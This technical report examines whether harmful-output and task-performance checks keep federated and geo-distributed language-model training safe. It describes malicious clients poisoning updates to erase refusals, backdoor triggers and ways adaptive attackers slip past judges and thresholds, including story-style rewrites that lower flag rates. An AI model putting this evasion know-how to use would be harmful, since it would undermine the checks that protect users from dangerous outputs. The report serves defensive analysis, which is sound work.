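# Can harmful-output checks and task-performance checks protect safety alignment in federated and geo-distributed language model training?

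## How many parties train one language model, and what the server can check

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without gathering the data in one place. Each party trains its own copy of the model and sends back only the change in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Geo-distributed training follows almost the same procedure, but its purpose is to join computers in distant places into a single training run. Developers now use both methods for large language models, and both can let outsiders change a model that other people will rely on. If the model has been trained to refuse dangerous requests, a party that sends in a harmful change may undo that training. A central server that collects the changes can test each one before accepting it, by giving the changed model harmful requests and checking its answers, and by measuring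 how well it does ordinary work. It is an open question whether these two tests are enough to keep the combined model safe when some parties are untrusted.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) named federated learning and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for phones. The text people type on their phones is excellent training data for a language model, but it also contains passwords and private messages, so in this design it never leaves the phone. The parties that hold the data are called clients, and the party that coordinates them is called the server.

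A run proceeds in rounds. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current global model. Each chosen client trains that model on its own data for one or more passes and sends the result back. The server averages the results to produce the global model for the next round.

Write $w_t$ for the weights of the global model at the start of round $t$, $w_{t+1}^k$ for the weights that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ for the number of training examples client $k$ has, and $n$ for the total over all clients in the round. Federated averaging (FedAvg) is then

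$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

It is often handier to work with changes. Let client $k$'s update be $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. Because the fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one, the same rule reads

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k .$$

If ten clients have 1,000 examples each, every update counts for 1/10 of the average. Suppose one of the model's weights is 0.50, nine clients raise it by 0.02, and the tenth lowers it by 0.10. The average change is (9 × 0.02 − 0.10) / 10 = 0.008, so the new value is 0.508 instead of the 0.52 it would have been if all ten had raised it by 0.02. If the tenth client had lowered the weight by 0.18, it would have cancelled out the other nine. Equal weighting fixes each client's share of the average but doesn't limit how large a change a client can send.

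Every round begins with the server sending everyone the same model, because averaging the weights of neural networks that started from different weights can produce a much worse network. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. When the two had started from different random weights, the averaged network was far worse than either. With the same starting weights, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than the better of the two.

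This design makes it hard for the server to check whether a client is honest. The server never sees the data, so it must either trust each client's reported $n_k$ or weight all clients equally. Honest updates also differ a good deal, because one person's typing is not representative of everyone's, so an unusual update is weak evidence of bad intent. The original paper mentions clients that send corrupted updates but puts them outside its scope, and it notes that clients must still place some trust in the server. The rest of this discussion assumes that the server is honest but that clients may not be.

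The server can build and test the model $w_t + \Delta_k$, which is the global model changed by client $k$'s update alone. It can't do this under secure aggregation, a form of cryptography that shows the server only the combined update. Nobody will use the tested model, because the server actually updates the global model with a combination of one tenth $\Delta_k$ and nine tenths other clients' updates.

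### Smaller updates with LoRA

A model with billions of weights is too large for most clients to retrain in full, or to upload every round. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a common way round this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original model and training a small correction to it. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the corrected matrix is

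$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is much smaller than either $d$ or $k$. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. $B$ starts at zero, so at the outset the corrected model behaves exactly like the original.

The saving is large in GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, where $d$ and $k$ can both be 12,288. A full matrix of that size has about 151 million entries, while the two small matrices together have 98,304 when $r = 4$. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in each layer of GPT-3 this way and shrank the file they had to store from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. On the tasks they tried, the adapted models did as well as fully retrained ones or better. A LoRA update can therefore have a large effect on a model even when it is a ten-thousandth of the model's size.

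With LoRA, a client sends two matrices, $A$ and $B$, and the server adds their product to the frozen weights to get an ordinary model that it can prompt. Combining several clients' updates takes more care, because averaging the $A$s and the $B$s separately is not the same as averaging the products. For example, suppose the matrices are single numbers, and one client sends 1 and 1 while another sends 3 and 3. The products are 1 and 9, and their mean is 5. Averaging the $A$s and the $B$s first gives 2 and 2, whose product is 4.

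### Training across distant sites

Conventional training of a large model needs thousands of processors that exchange data at every step, which is practical only inside one building with very fast cabling. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, showed how to train a model with far less communication. Its method is a variant of FedAvg in which each client is a cluster of processors that trains for several hundred steps before communicating. The server then averages the clients' changes and applies the average to the model.

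In the main experiment, eight clients trained a model with 150 million weights in 128 rounds of 500 steps each. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower perplexity means better text prediction), compared with 15.30 for conventional training with the same amount of data and computation, and the clients communicated 500 times less. Perplexity was only 2.9 percent higher with 1,000 steps between exchanges than with 50.

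Unlike plain FedAvg, DiLoCo applies the average with momentum, so part of the direction from earlier rounds carries over into the current one. An update that the server accepts therefore keeps moving the model for some rounds afterwards. Google has continued this work, most recently in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

Geo-distributed training follows nearly the same procedure as federated learning, but its purpose is to pool computing power, and it need not keep data private. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes the term "distributed training" for a run that one organisation coordinates across several data centres, and "decentralised training" for one in which a community supplies the computers without a central body in charge. Companies are considering distributed training because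 electricity is scarce. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres before they resort to it. Community projects aim to build models that no large company controls. A company that links its own data centres has little reason to suspect its clients, so the checks matter once strangers can join.

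The two settings also differ in what clients send. In federated fine-tuning, a client trains on private data and sends an update, often just the LoRA matrices. The server never sees the data, so it cannot check whether the update fits them. In geo-distributed training, the client usually sends a compressed update to the whole model, and the data tend to come from a public collection that the organisers have divided among the clients. Organisers who know which data a client was assigned can check whether its update fits them.

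### Open training runs in 2026

Early community runs admitted only approved participants. That has changed, though "open" still comes with conditions.

| Run | Weights | Training text (tokens, i.e. word pieces) | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants, at most about 14 machines |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants |
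| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 processors |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Anyone with a graphics processor and a fast enough connection |

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest of these. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with no more than 20 in any round. Participants needed B200s, data-centre hardware that few individuals own. According to the newsletter Import AI's *ImportAI 449*, people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024, but it is a bit old-fashioned for 2026. The run used a blockchain network called Bittensor to coordinate participants. The model's developer, Covenant AI, left that network on 10 April 2026 in a dispute over governance, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*.

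Pluralis-8B was easier to join. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards on internet connections, took part over 40 days. Once a gatekeeping program had admitted them, they could join and leave as they liked. Pluralis, the company behind the run, finished a shorter test run of a 13-billion-weight model in September 2026, according to its *What is Agora?*, and its home page invites people to apply to help plan later runs. Nous Research is more cautious with its Psyche network. Its *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* says that the company will screen providers of computing power during the test phase and open the network over time. Its *The Next Phase of Psyche* announces a move from the single Consilience run to several models in parallel.

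These projects do check the updates that strangers send them, but for the problems that concern the projects themselves. In Covenant-72B, a validator sampled participants each round and measured how well the model predicted small batches of text before and after applying each one's update. It lowered the score of any participant whose update helped more on random text than on the text they were assigned to train on, a likely sign of copying. The system also rescaled updates by their size so that none could dominate. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates each round and about 17 had theirs included. These checks resemble the task-performance check, and the score doesn't measure whether the model would still refuse a dangerous request.

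Harmful-output checks face a more basic difficulty in the Pluralis design, which splits the model into seven consecutive stages. Each contributor holds one stage and shares only 5 percent of that stage's weights at a time. An operator can't prompt this contribution on its own and would have to combine it with the other six stages before running the check. The gatekeeping program provides a different kind of protection by verifying the software that each contributor runs.

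Both open runs were also pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict text, mostly from web pages. Covenant AI did the later chat training separately and offline. A model at the pretraining stage has had little or no training to refuse harmful requests, so a harmful-output check has little to protect. The check has more to protect when outsiders fine-tune a chat model that already refuses such requests, and the rest of this report focuses on that case.

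Some designs have no server. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), which covers training on phones and other small devices, describes versions in which devices combine one another's models directly, so each device would have to run any checks itself. As of 2025, Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralised training protocol, and the Pluralis-8B run still depended on the company's own machines.

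### Safety alignment and malicious clients

Safety alignment here means a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, or answer them safely, while still helping with ordinary ones. A model that refuses everything does not meet this definition, because it is harmless but not helpful. Developers instil safety alignment after pretraining. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes the usual aim as a model that is harmless, helpful and honest, and includes information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers among the things developers try to suppress.

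A malicious client deliberately sends updates meant to serve some purpose other than the agreed training. Here the purpose is to make the global model give harmful answers. A broken machine, by contrast, produces errors that nobody chose. A test that catches most random errors may do poorly against errors that someone chose because the test misses them.

A careless malicious client trains its copy of the model on harmful answers and sends the result without trying to evade the server's checks. An adaptive attacker knows which checks the server runs and designs its update to pass them. It may plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, such as a certain phrase. On inputs without the trigger, the model acts as its developers intended.

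### The two checks, and the claim that they are enough

In a harmful-output check, the server sends harmful requests to the model produced by a client's update and rejects the update if too many of the answers are harmful. In a task-performance check, it tests the same model on ordinary tasks and rejects the update if the model does too badly. Tang, Tang and colleagues named these checks Malicious Output Scrutiny and Task Performance Check in *Ghost in the Cloud* (ICLR 2026).

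"The two checks protect safety alignment" can mean quite different things. The strong version is a guarantee, and it needs some notation. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the threat model: the set of attackers against whom the guarantee should hold. A threat model has to settle how many clients an attacker controls, how many rounds they take part in, what they may send, and what they know about the checks, including whether they have seen the test questions. For an attacker $A$ in that set, let $h_A(w)$ be the probability that a model with weights $w$ gives a harmful answer to an input of the kind it will meet in use. The model counts as unsafe if $h_A(w)$ is above some limit $\tau$. Assume that the model was safe when training began, and let $w_T$ be the global model at the end, after the server has checked every update and combined those it accepted. The claim is that

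$$\Pr\big[\,h_A(w_T) > \tau\,\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } A \in \mathcal{A},$$

with $\delta$ a small number. In words: whichever attacker within the threat model turns up, the server will almost never accept updates that make the global model unsafe on the inputs it will meet in use. The probability covers everything left to chance, such as which test questions the server draws and which clients it picks.

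It also covers the whole run. If each round has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting something bad through, the chance of this happening at least once in 128 rounds (the number in the main DiLoCo experiment) is about 12 percent.

The subscript in $h_A$ is needed because the inputs the model will receive in use depend on the attacker. An attacker who has planted a trigger can later include it in requests to the model, or tell others how to. Suppose that one ordinary request in a million contains the trigger. Averaged over ordinary requests, the model then looks almost perfectly safe, but anyone who knows the trigger can get a harmful answer whenever they like. A guarantee that doesn't count those people as users would be true but of little help.

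The checks must also accept most updates from honest clients, including clients with unusual data. Without this condition the claim is trivial, because a server that rejects every update satisfies the inequality but trains nothing. Every threshold in the checks is a compromise between accepting bad updates and rejecting good ones.

The weak version of the claim is that the checks stop careless attackers, and there is some evidence for it. Tang and colleagues report that both checks work against naive attacks, but that a client who prepares for the checks can get past them. The weak claim is still useful to someone running a training project, because a test that takes little compute is worth running if it rejects clumsy attempts. But evidence from attackers somebody has tried, even a thousand rejected updates from careless clients, does not establish the strong claim, which covers every attacker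 in $\mathcal{A}$. A single attacker within the threat model who succeeds more often than $\delta$ allows would refute it, and the defender would then have to improve the checks or argue for a narrower threat model.

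## The harmful-output check

To run the harmful-output check on the update from client $k$ in round $t$, the server takes these steps:

1. Add the client's update to the current global model, which gives a test model with weights $w_t + \Delta_k$.
2. Draw $n$ harmful requests from a pool.
3. Have the test model answer each request.
4. Give each request and its answer to a judge, which either flags the answer as harmful or passes it as safe.
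5. Count the flagged answers, $F$. If $F/n$ is above a threshold $c$, reject the update. Otherwise send it on for averaging.

The judge can be a rule that searches for refusal phrases, a model trained to classify answers, or a general-purpose chat model with written instructions. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The server should run the test model with the same randomness it will have in use, or it will miss requests that only occasionally produce harmful answers.

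### What a clean result means

Let $p$ be the probability that the test model gives a harmful answer to a request from the pool, and let $s$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful answers that it flags. Assume for now that the judge never flags a safe answer. Each answer then gets a flag with probability $ps$, and the chance that $n$ answers produce no flag at all is

$$(1 - ps)^n .$$

If 5 percent of answers are harmful, the judge flags 80 percent of those, and the server sends 100 questions, the chance that no answer is flagged is about 1.7 percent. The check is much weaker against rarer harm. At a harmful rate of 1 percent, the same 100 questions produce no flag 45 percent of the time, and the server needs about 520 questions to reduce that to 1.5 percent.

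The same reasoning gives an upper limit on $p$ after a clean result. The limit is the largest harmful rate at which a clean result would still have a 5 percent chance, and it is close to $3/n$ for large $n$. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 entries. A model that gives no harmful answer to any of them has a harmful rate below about 0.58 percent on requests of that kind, with 95 percent confidence. If the judge catches only 80 percent of harmful answers, the limit rises to 0.72 percent. Even at a rate of 0.58 percent, someone who makes 100 such requests has a 44 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

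The limit applies only to requests like those on the list, and strictly only if the list is a random sample of them. It doesn't cover the harmful rate for other requests, including rewordings of the same ones. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares five models on harmful requests in several forms, including English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. It concludes that testing one fixed wording of each request understates how much a model's safety varies with the form. A server can extend the limit to more forms by adding them to its pool, but the limit still won't cover a trigger that nobody thought to include. A published list has the further weakness that clients can read it.

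### An attack that the check suits

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, studied careless malicious clients. They simulated ten clients with 500 training examples each. Seven trained on ordinary chat data, and three on harmful requests with harmful answers. The clients used LoRA to train a shared model, Meta's Llama2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, for 100 rounds. In each round the server drew three clients at random, and each of them trained for ten steps. About 71 percent of draws include at least one malicious client, and each malicious client's update makes up a third of that round's average.

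Ye and colleagues tested the resulting global model on AdvBench and scored its answers with two methods. String matching looks for stock refusal phrases. MD-Judge is a language model that classifies each pair of request and answer as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of answers that each method judged safe, first without malicious clients and then with them.

| Honest clients' data | Malicious clients' data | String matching | MD-Judge |
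|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 82.88% → 49.81% | 66.15% → 25.96% |
| LMSYS-Chat | Machine-written | 82.88% → 43.27% | 66.15% → 11.35% |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 79.04% → 38.65% | 43.27% → 12.31% |
| WildChat | Machine-written | 79.04% → 30.58% | 43.27% → 5.78% |

These large falls don't depend on having three malicious clients. With WildChat and BeaverTails, one malicious client in ten lowered the string-matching score from 79.04 to 54.81 percent. Runs with 50 and 100 clients, 30 percent of them malicious, gave similar results, as did a run with another model, Mistral-7B. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) has since reused the data and the scores with newer models. The harm was also hard to see in the weights, because honest and malicious clients both trained the model to answer in detail, so their updates looked much the same. Testing what the model writes is therefore an obvious thing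 to try.

This evidence supports the check only indirectly, though, because the scores are for the global model, while the check scores a model changed by one client's update. A malicious client's own model is probably less safe than an average that includes honest clients, but ten training steps may not change it much in a single round. The base model had also only been pretrained. It presumably learned whatever it did about refusing from the honest clients' data, so the experiment mostly shows malicious clients preventing a model from becoming safe. Undoing the training of a chat model that already refuses harmful requests may be easier or harder than preventing a model from learning to refuse.

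### How often judges are wrong

The two scoring methods give very different results for the same answers. With WildChat and no malicious clients, string matching passed 411 of the 520 answers and MD-Judge passed 225. Some of that gap arises because string matching tests for a refusal and MD-Judge tests for harmful content, and an answer can contain neither. But the order reversed when Ye and colleagues retrained one of the attacked models on safe answers, with string matching passing 77.31 percent and MD-Judge 84.23 percent.

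Human labels are needed to determine which judge is right. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four openly available safety judges on 100 answers. A majority of three human annotators had labeled half of the answers harmful. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the answers in other styles while keeping the content. New human labels matched the old ones almost perfectly, so a good judge should have given the same verdicts as before. The table shows the results for the original answers and for a version written as stories.

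| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original → story | Safe answers flagged, original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |

Each rate comes from 50 answers, so one answer changes it by two points. WildGuard's 2 percent reflects a single miss, and its true rate could be as high as about 11 percent. The differences between judges are much bigger than that. With ShieldGemma's sensitivity of 50 percent, a model that gives 5 percent harmful answers has an 8 percent chance of getting through 100 questions without a flag, compared with 1.7 percent in the earlier example.

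Judges also differ in the direction of their errors. *SARSteer* (2025), which studies models that take audio input, compares a language-model judge with human labels on 500 answers. The judge missed 3 of the 186 harmful answers and flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, agreed with humans on 93 percent of 200 answers, but its mistakes mostly made the models look safer than they were. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority vote of five judges matched human labels of harmfulness on 89.6 percent of 500 answers. The human annotators didn't fully agree among themselves, so some of the remaining disagreements may have no correct answer.

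High agreement between judges can be misleading when harmful answers are rare. In *Single Canonical Prompts*, two judges from different companies agreed on 95.2 percent of 250 answers, but most of the answers they agreed on were plainly safe. They disagreed on the other 12, even though one of them flagged only 21 answers in total.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results. Humans labeled 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and considered only 1,437 of them harmful, so more than three quarters of the flags were false alarms. Four other judges then classified a selection of these answers, half harmful and half safe, and on average did little better than guessing. This test is harder than one a server would normally run, because the first judge had already removed the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and most of the answers came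 from prompts engineered to break the model. But the HarmBench classifier was also right only 45 percent of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests. Adding judges didn't solve the problem, because for some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

Shared mistakes of that kind matter because the formula $(1 - ps)^n$ assumes that misses are independent. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are fairly good at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, but generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. If an update damages safety in a field where the judge recognises almost no unsafe answers, $s$ is close to zero there, and asking ten times as many questions in that field will hardly help.

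Better instructions to the judge probably won't fix this. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tests judges on human-labelled data in five languages and finds that they mostly apply their own definition of harm even when given a custom policy. If a project training a medical assistant told the judge to allow talk of drug doses, for example, the judge might still flag it as harmful. A server operator whose definition differs from the judge's will probably have to train a new judge, or at least label enough answers by hand to learn how far the two definitions differ.

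### Setting the threshold

The calculation so far has ignored false alarms. Let $f$ be the share of safe answers that the judge flags. The probability that any one answer gets a flag is then

$$\varphi = ps + (1 - p)f .$$

Even a low false-alarm rate makes the check much less effective. With 100 questions, a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, an entirely safe model gets two flags on average, so the server can't reject an update at the first flag. If the server tolerates five flags, it will reject an entirely safe model 1.5 percent of the time. But a model that gives 5 percent harmful answers will pass 46 percent of the time, compared with 1.7 percent if there were no false alarms and the server rejected at the first flag. Asking more questions reduces both kinds of error. With 520 questions and up to 18 flags allowed, each falls to about 1 percent.

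A server that knows $s$ and $f$ can also work back from the flagged share to the true harmful rate:

$$p = \frac{\varphi - f}{s - f} .$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which goes back to a 1978 paper on imperfect screening tests. The server has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from answers that people have labelled, which adds error, and the paper gives a formula for the total. With WildGuard's original rates, 98 percent sensitivity and 12 percent false alarms, a flagged share of 16.3 percent corresponds to a harmful rate of 5 percent. If the two rates come from 50 labelled answers each and the test has 520 questions, the standard error of that estimate (the typical size of its chance error) is 5.4 points, which makes the estimate close to useless. Nearly all of the error comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm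 rate. With 1,000 labelled safe answers instead of 50, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

So hand-labelled answers can help more than extra test questions. They should also come from the model under test. Plain refusals are presumably easier to recognise as safe than the safe answers in Eiras and colleagues' sample, so the false-alarm rate may be far below 12 percent for a model that mostly refuses.

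None of this determines how much harm the server should tolerate, and Ye and colleagues' results without malicious clients show why that is hard to decide. Honest training on LMSYS-Chat left 17 percent of answers unsafe by string matching and 34 percent by MD-Judge. For WildChat the figures were 21 and 57 percent. A limit of 30 percent would therefore accept both models under string matching and reject both under MD-Judge. When half of the honest clients' data consisted of programming exercises, 40 percent of answers were unsafe by string matching, only five points lower than in the run with one malicious client in ten, so the server can't tell from the score alone which kind of client it is dealing with.

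MD-Judge separates attacked from attack-free runs better. Under plain FedAvg, every attack-free model that Ye and colleagues scored with it gave at least 42 percent safe answers, and every attacked model gave at most 26 percent. A threshold of one-third safe answers would have classified all of these models correctly, but it would also have let through models that give harmful answers to most of the harmful requests. A project that starts from a well-aligned chat model can presumably set a much stricter threshold.

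Alternatively, the server can compare each test model with the current global model and reject updates that make it noticeably worse. This accounts for the level of harm already present, but lets that level rise gradually from round to round. Sampling error also limits how small a change the server can detect. Near MD-Judge's attack-free score of 66 percent, the difference between two models on 520 questions each has a standard error of about 2.9 points. The 40-point fall in the first row of the table of attack results is about 14 times that, so the server would easily detect it. A 3-point fall is about one standard error, and chance alone often produces a change that large. To detect a 3-point fall 80 percent of the time, with a two-sided false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the server would need about 3,900 separate questions for each model.

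The check can measure the difference more precisely by giving both models the same questions and counting the answers that change. If 26 of 520 answers turn from safe to harmful and 10 turn from harmful to safe, the share of safe answers again falls by about 3 points, but the standard error is only 1.1 points because the 484 unchanged answers add almost no uncertainty. How much this helps depends on how many answers would change if the same model answered twice.

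The number of tests also matters, since three clients a round for 100 rounds makes 300 tests. If the server rejects every update that falls short by more than 1.6 standard errors, it will reject about 15 of 300 harmless updates. A limit of three standard errors would reduce that to fewer than one. However, with the larger standard error of 2.9 points, an update that lowers safety by 9 points would then pass about half the time.

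Comparing two models can also mislead if the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each, and asking more questions doesn't fix this. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language-model judges mark exam answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, one judge told right from wrong answers moderately well for Qwen but hardly at all for Gemma. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, one of the comparisons came out confidently in the wrong direction.

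Fiedler's judges marked correctness rather than harm, and his two models come from different companies, so they differ far more than a model does before and after one client's update. But an update can easily change a model's style, and the results of Eiras and colleagues indicate that this is enough to change a judge's error rates. Suppose an update teaches the model to answer in the style of a story, and the server uses the HarmBench classifier with the error rates in their table. If the true harmful rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent, the flagged share falls from 29 to 24 percent, and the update appears to have made the model safer. An honest client training on fiction could cause the same shift in style unintentionally. To guard against this, the server needs human labels for some of the updated model's answers as well as the old model's.

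### What the check costs

In Ye and colleagues' set-up, a full harmful-output check would put 520 questions to each of three clients in each of 100 rounds, producing 156,000 answers. Testing the global model every round for comparison would add 52,000, bringing the total to 208,000, which is too many for people to read. The human labels behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* number less than a twentieth of that total, and producing them took a hired labelling service as well as the researchers' own work.

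The check also requires considerable computation. Each client trained on 160 examples per round, so the whole run used 48,000 training examples, and the check would produce more than three answers for each of them. Every answer must then be judged. String matching takes almost no computation, while a language model adds a second large computation for every answer. The check adds less computation relative to training in geo-distributed training, where a client may train for hundreds of steps between exchanges and the server has fewer updates to test for the same amount of training.

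A server can save some of this work by asking a few questions first. If 60 percent of a model's answers are harmful and the judge catches 80 percent of those, the chance of seeing no flag in ten answers is about one in 700. Ten questions are enough to raise suspicion about the most careless clients, and the server can then run the full test before rejecting anyone. But it also has to run the full test on every update that looks clean after ten questions, which is most updates if most clients are honest.

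## The task-performance check

The task-performance check tests whether the model can still do its ordinary tasks after a client's update. The server keeps some test data that clients don't train on, adds the update to the global model, and measures how well the resulting model performs on that data. It can measure accuracy, which is the share of questions the model gets right, or loss, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the words that actually come next in a text. Measuring loss takes little compute because the model only assigns probabilities to existing text, without generating answers that a judge would have to grade.

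The check comes in two forms. In the absolute form, the server sets a fixed limit. Let $L(w, D)$ be the average loss of a model with weights $w$ on test material $D$. The server accepts the update from client $k$ if

$$L(w_t + \Delta_k, D) \le \ell .$$

In the relative form, the server scores how much the update improves the model:

$$S_k = L(w_t, D) - L(w_t + \Delta_k, D) .$$

A positive score means the model predicts the test text better with the update than without it. The server can reject every update below a minimum score, or rank the clients and keep the best.

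The two forms can disagree. Suppose the limit $\ell$ is 2.50. An update that raises the global model's loss from 2.30 to 2.45 passes the absolute test even though its score is −0.15. Early in a run, when the global model's loss might be 3.00, an honest update that lowers it to 2.90 fails the absolute test even though its score is +0.10.

### From spam filters to federated learning

The relative form of this check is older than federated learning. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) studied attackers who send emails to corrupt a filter that learns from the mail it receives. The paper's defence, Reject On Negative Impact, trained the filter on 20 emails with and without a suspect message, compared its errors on 50 other emails, and averaged the difference over five random draws. Every message from attacks meant to damage the filter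 broadly reduced the number of legitimate emails it classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. None of the 120 ordinary spam messages tested reduced that number by more than 4.4, so a threshold between the two values caught all of these attack messages and none of the ordinary spam.

The defence failed against attackers who wanted the filter to block one particular future email. The test sample didn't include that email, so the test didn't detect the damage, and the attack messages looked like any other spam. A later variant by Suciu and colleagues measures only the effect on the kind of decision the attacker wants to change, which works if the defender knows what that is. The harmful-output check uses the same approach.

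Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, brought the idea to distributed training. Their score subtracts a penalty for large updates. In the notation used here it is

$$L(w_t, D) - L(w_t + \Delta_k, D) - \lambda \lVert \Delta_k \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\lVert \Delta_k \rVert$ is the size of the update and $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts. The penalty is there because honest updates can more easily cancel out a small bad change than a large one. The server ranks the clients by score, discards the lowest $b$, and averages the rest.

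This can work even when most clients are faulty, as long as $b$ is at least the number of faulty ones. Suppose 12 of 20 clients are faulty and the server discards the 12 lowest-scoring updates. If the eight it keeps and the eight honest updates are each ranked by score, every kept update scores at least as well as the honest update of the same rank. Some of the eight may still be faulty, but only if they score at least as well as the honest updates they displaced.

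Xie and colleagues prove that training with this rule converges under certain assumptions. One is that the server's test loss equals, on average, the loss that training is meant to reduce. The server must also draw fresh test examples after the updates arrive, so that clients can't prepare for them. In the experiments, which trained an image classifier with 20 clients, four test examples per round were enough. But the theorem covers only that one loss, so if the loss doesn't measure refusals, an update that removes them can count as harmless.

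Fang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, tested two further versions. For each client, the server combines the clients' models with and without that client's model and compares the two results on a small validation set. One version removes the clients that raise the error rate most, and the other removes those that raise the loss most. The number removed equals the assumed maximum number of malicious clients. In the experiments, 20 of 100 clients were malicious and tried to make a handwritten-digit classifier inaccurate. The server had 100 validation images.

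The table gives the final error rates for three ways of combining the models. The trimmed mean drops extreme values of each weight before averaging, the median takes the middle value of each weight, and Krum picks the model closest to its neighbours. The first two rows show results under the same attack, and the last row shows results under a different one.

| Combining rule | No attack | Attack, no check | Attack, error-rate check | Attack, loss check |
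|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% |
| Median | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% |

The loss check fully undid the attack in the first two rows, but with Krum it left the model wrong more than half the time. With the median, the error-rate check gave worse results than no check, and Fang and colleagues attribute such cases to the removal of honest clients' models. The loss check may have worked better because one client among 100 rarely changes how the model classifies any of 100 images, while loss also reflects small changes in the model's confidence.

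Most of these defences were built for an attacker who wants the model to do badly at its task, so the server measures what the attacker is trying to damage. Fang and colleagues say their work is limited to such attackers. An attacker who wants a chat model to help with dangerous requests does not need to make it worse at anything else.

### How an open run scores strangers

The Covenant-72B run used a scoring method called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, with a smaller run that trained a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join, and the network paid contributors in tokens with real value, so people had a reason to claim payment for work they hadn't done. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026), a research agenda, uses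 Gauntlet as its example of a system that rewards anonymous contributors by their effect on the loss.

In the 1.2-billion-weight run, the validator, which acts as the server, computed $S_k$ on random training text for five participants in each round. It first scaled each update down, because a single contribution is noisier than an average and too large a step often increases the loss. The scores still varied widely between rounds, even for a participant whose behavior didn't change, so the validator fed only the ranking of the five into a rating system designed for multiplayer games.

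The test for copying, which compares an update's effect on assigned and random text, feeds a running average, $\mu_k$:

$$\mu_k \leftarrow \gamma \mu_k + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(S_k^{\text{assigned}} - S_k^{\text{random}}\big) .$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how slowly the average changes. A participant who does the assigned work tends to have a positive $\mu_k$, while a copier's drifts towards zero. The final score is $\mu_k$ times the rating, so a copier's score ends up close to zero.

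The validator also runs tests that take less compute, to catch broken machines. It multiplies $\mu_k$ by 0.75 if an update arrives late or in the wrong format, or if the participant's model has drifted more than about three steps from the validator's. Five failures in a row cut $\mu_k$ by about three quarters. Each round's average includes only the updates from the 15 participants with the highest scores. Payment rises with the square of a participant's lead over the lowest score, so twice the lead earns four times as much. This rule is meant to make one strong contribution pay better than several weak ones.

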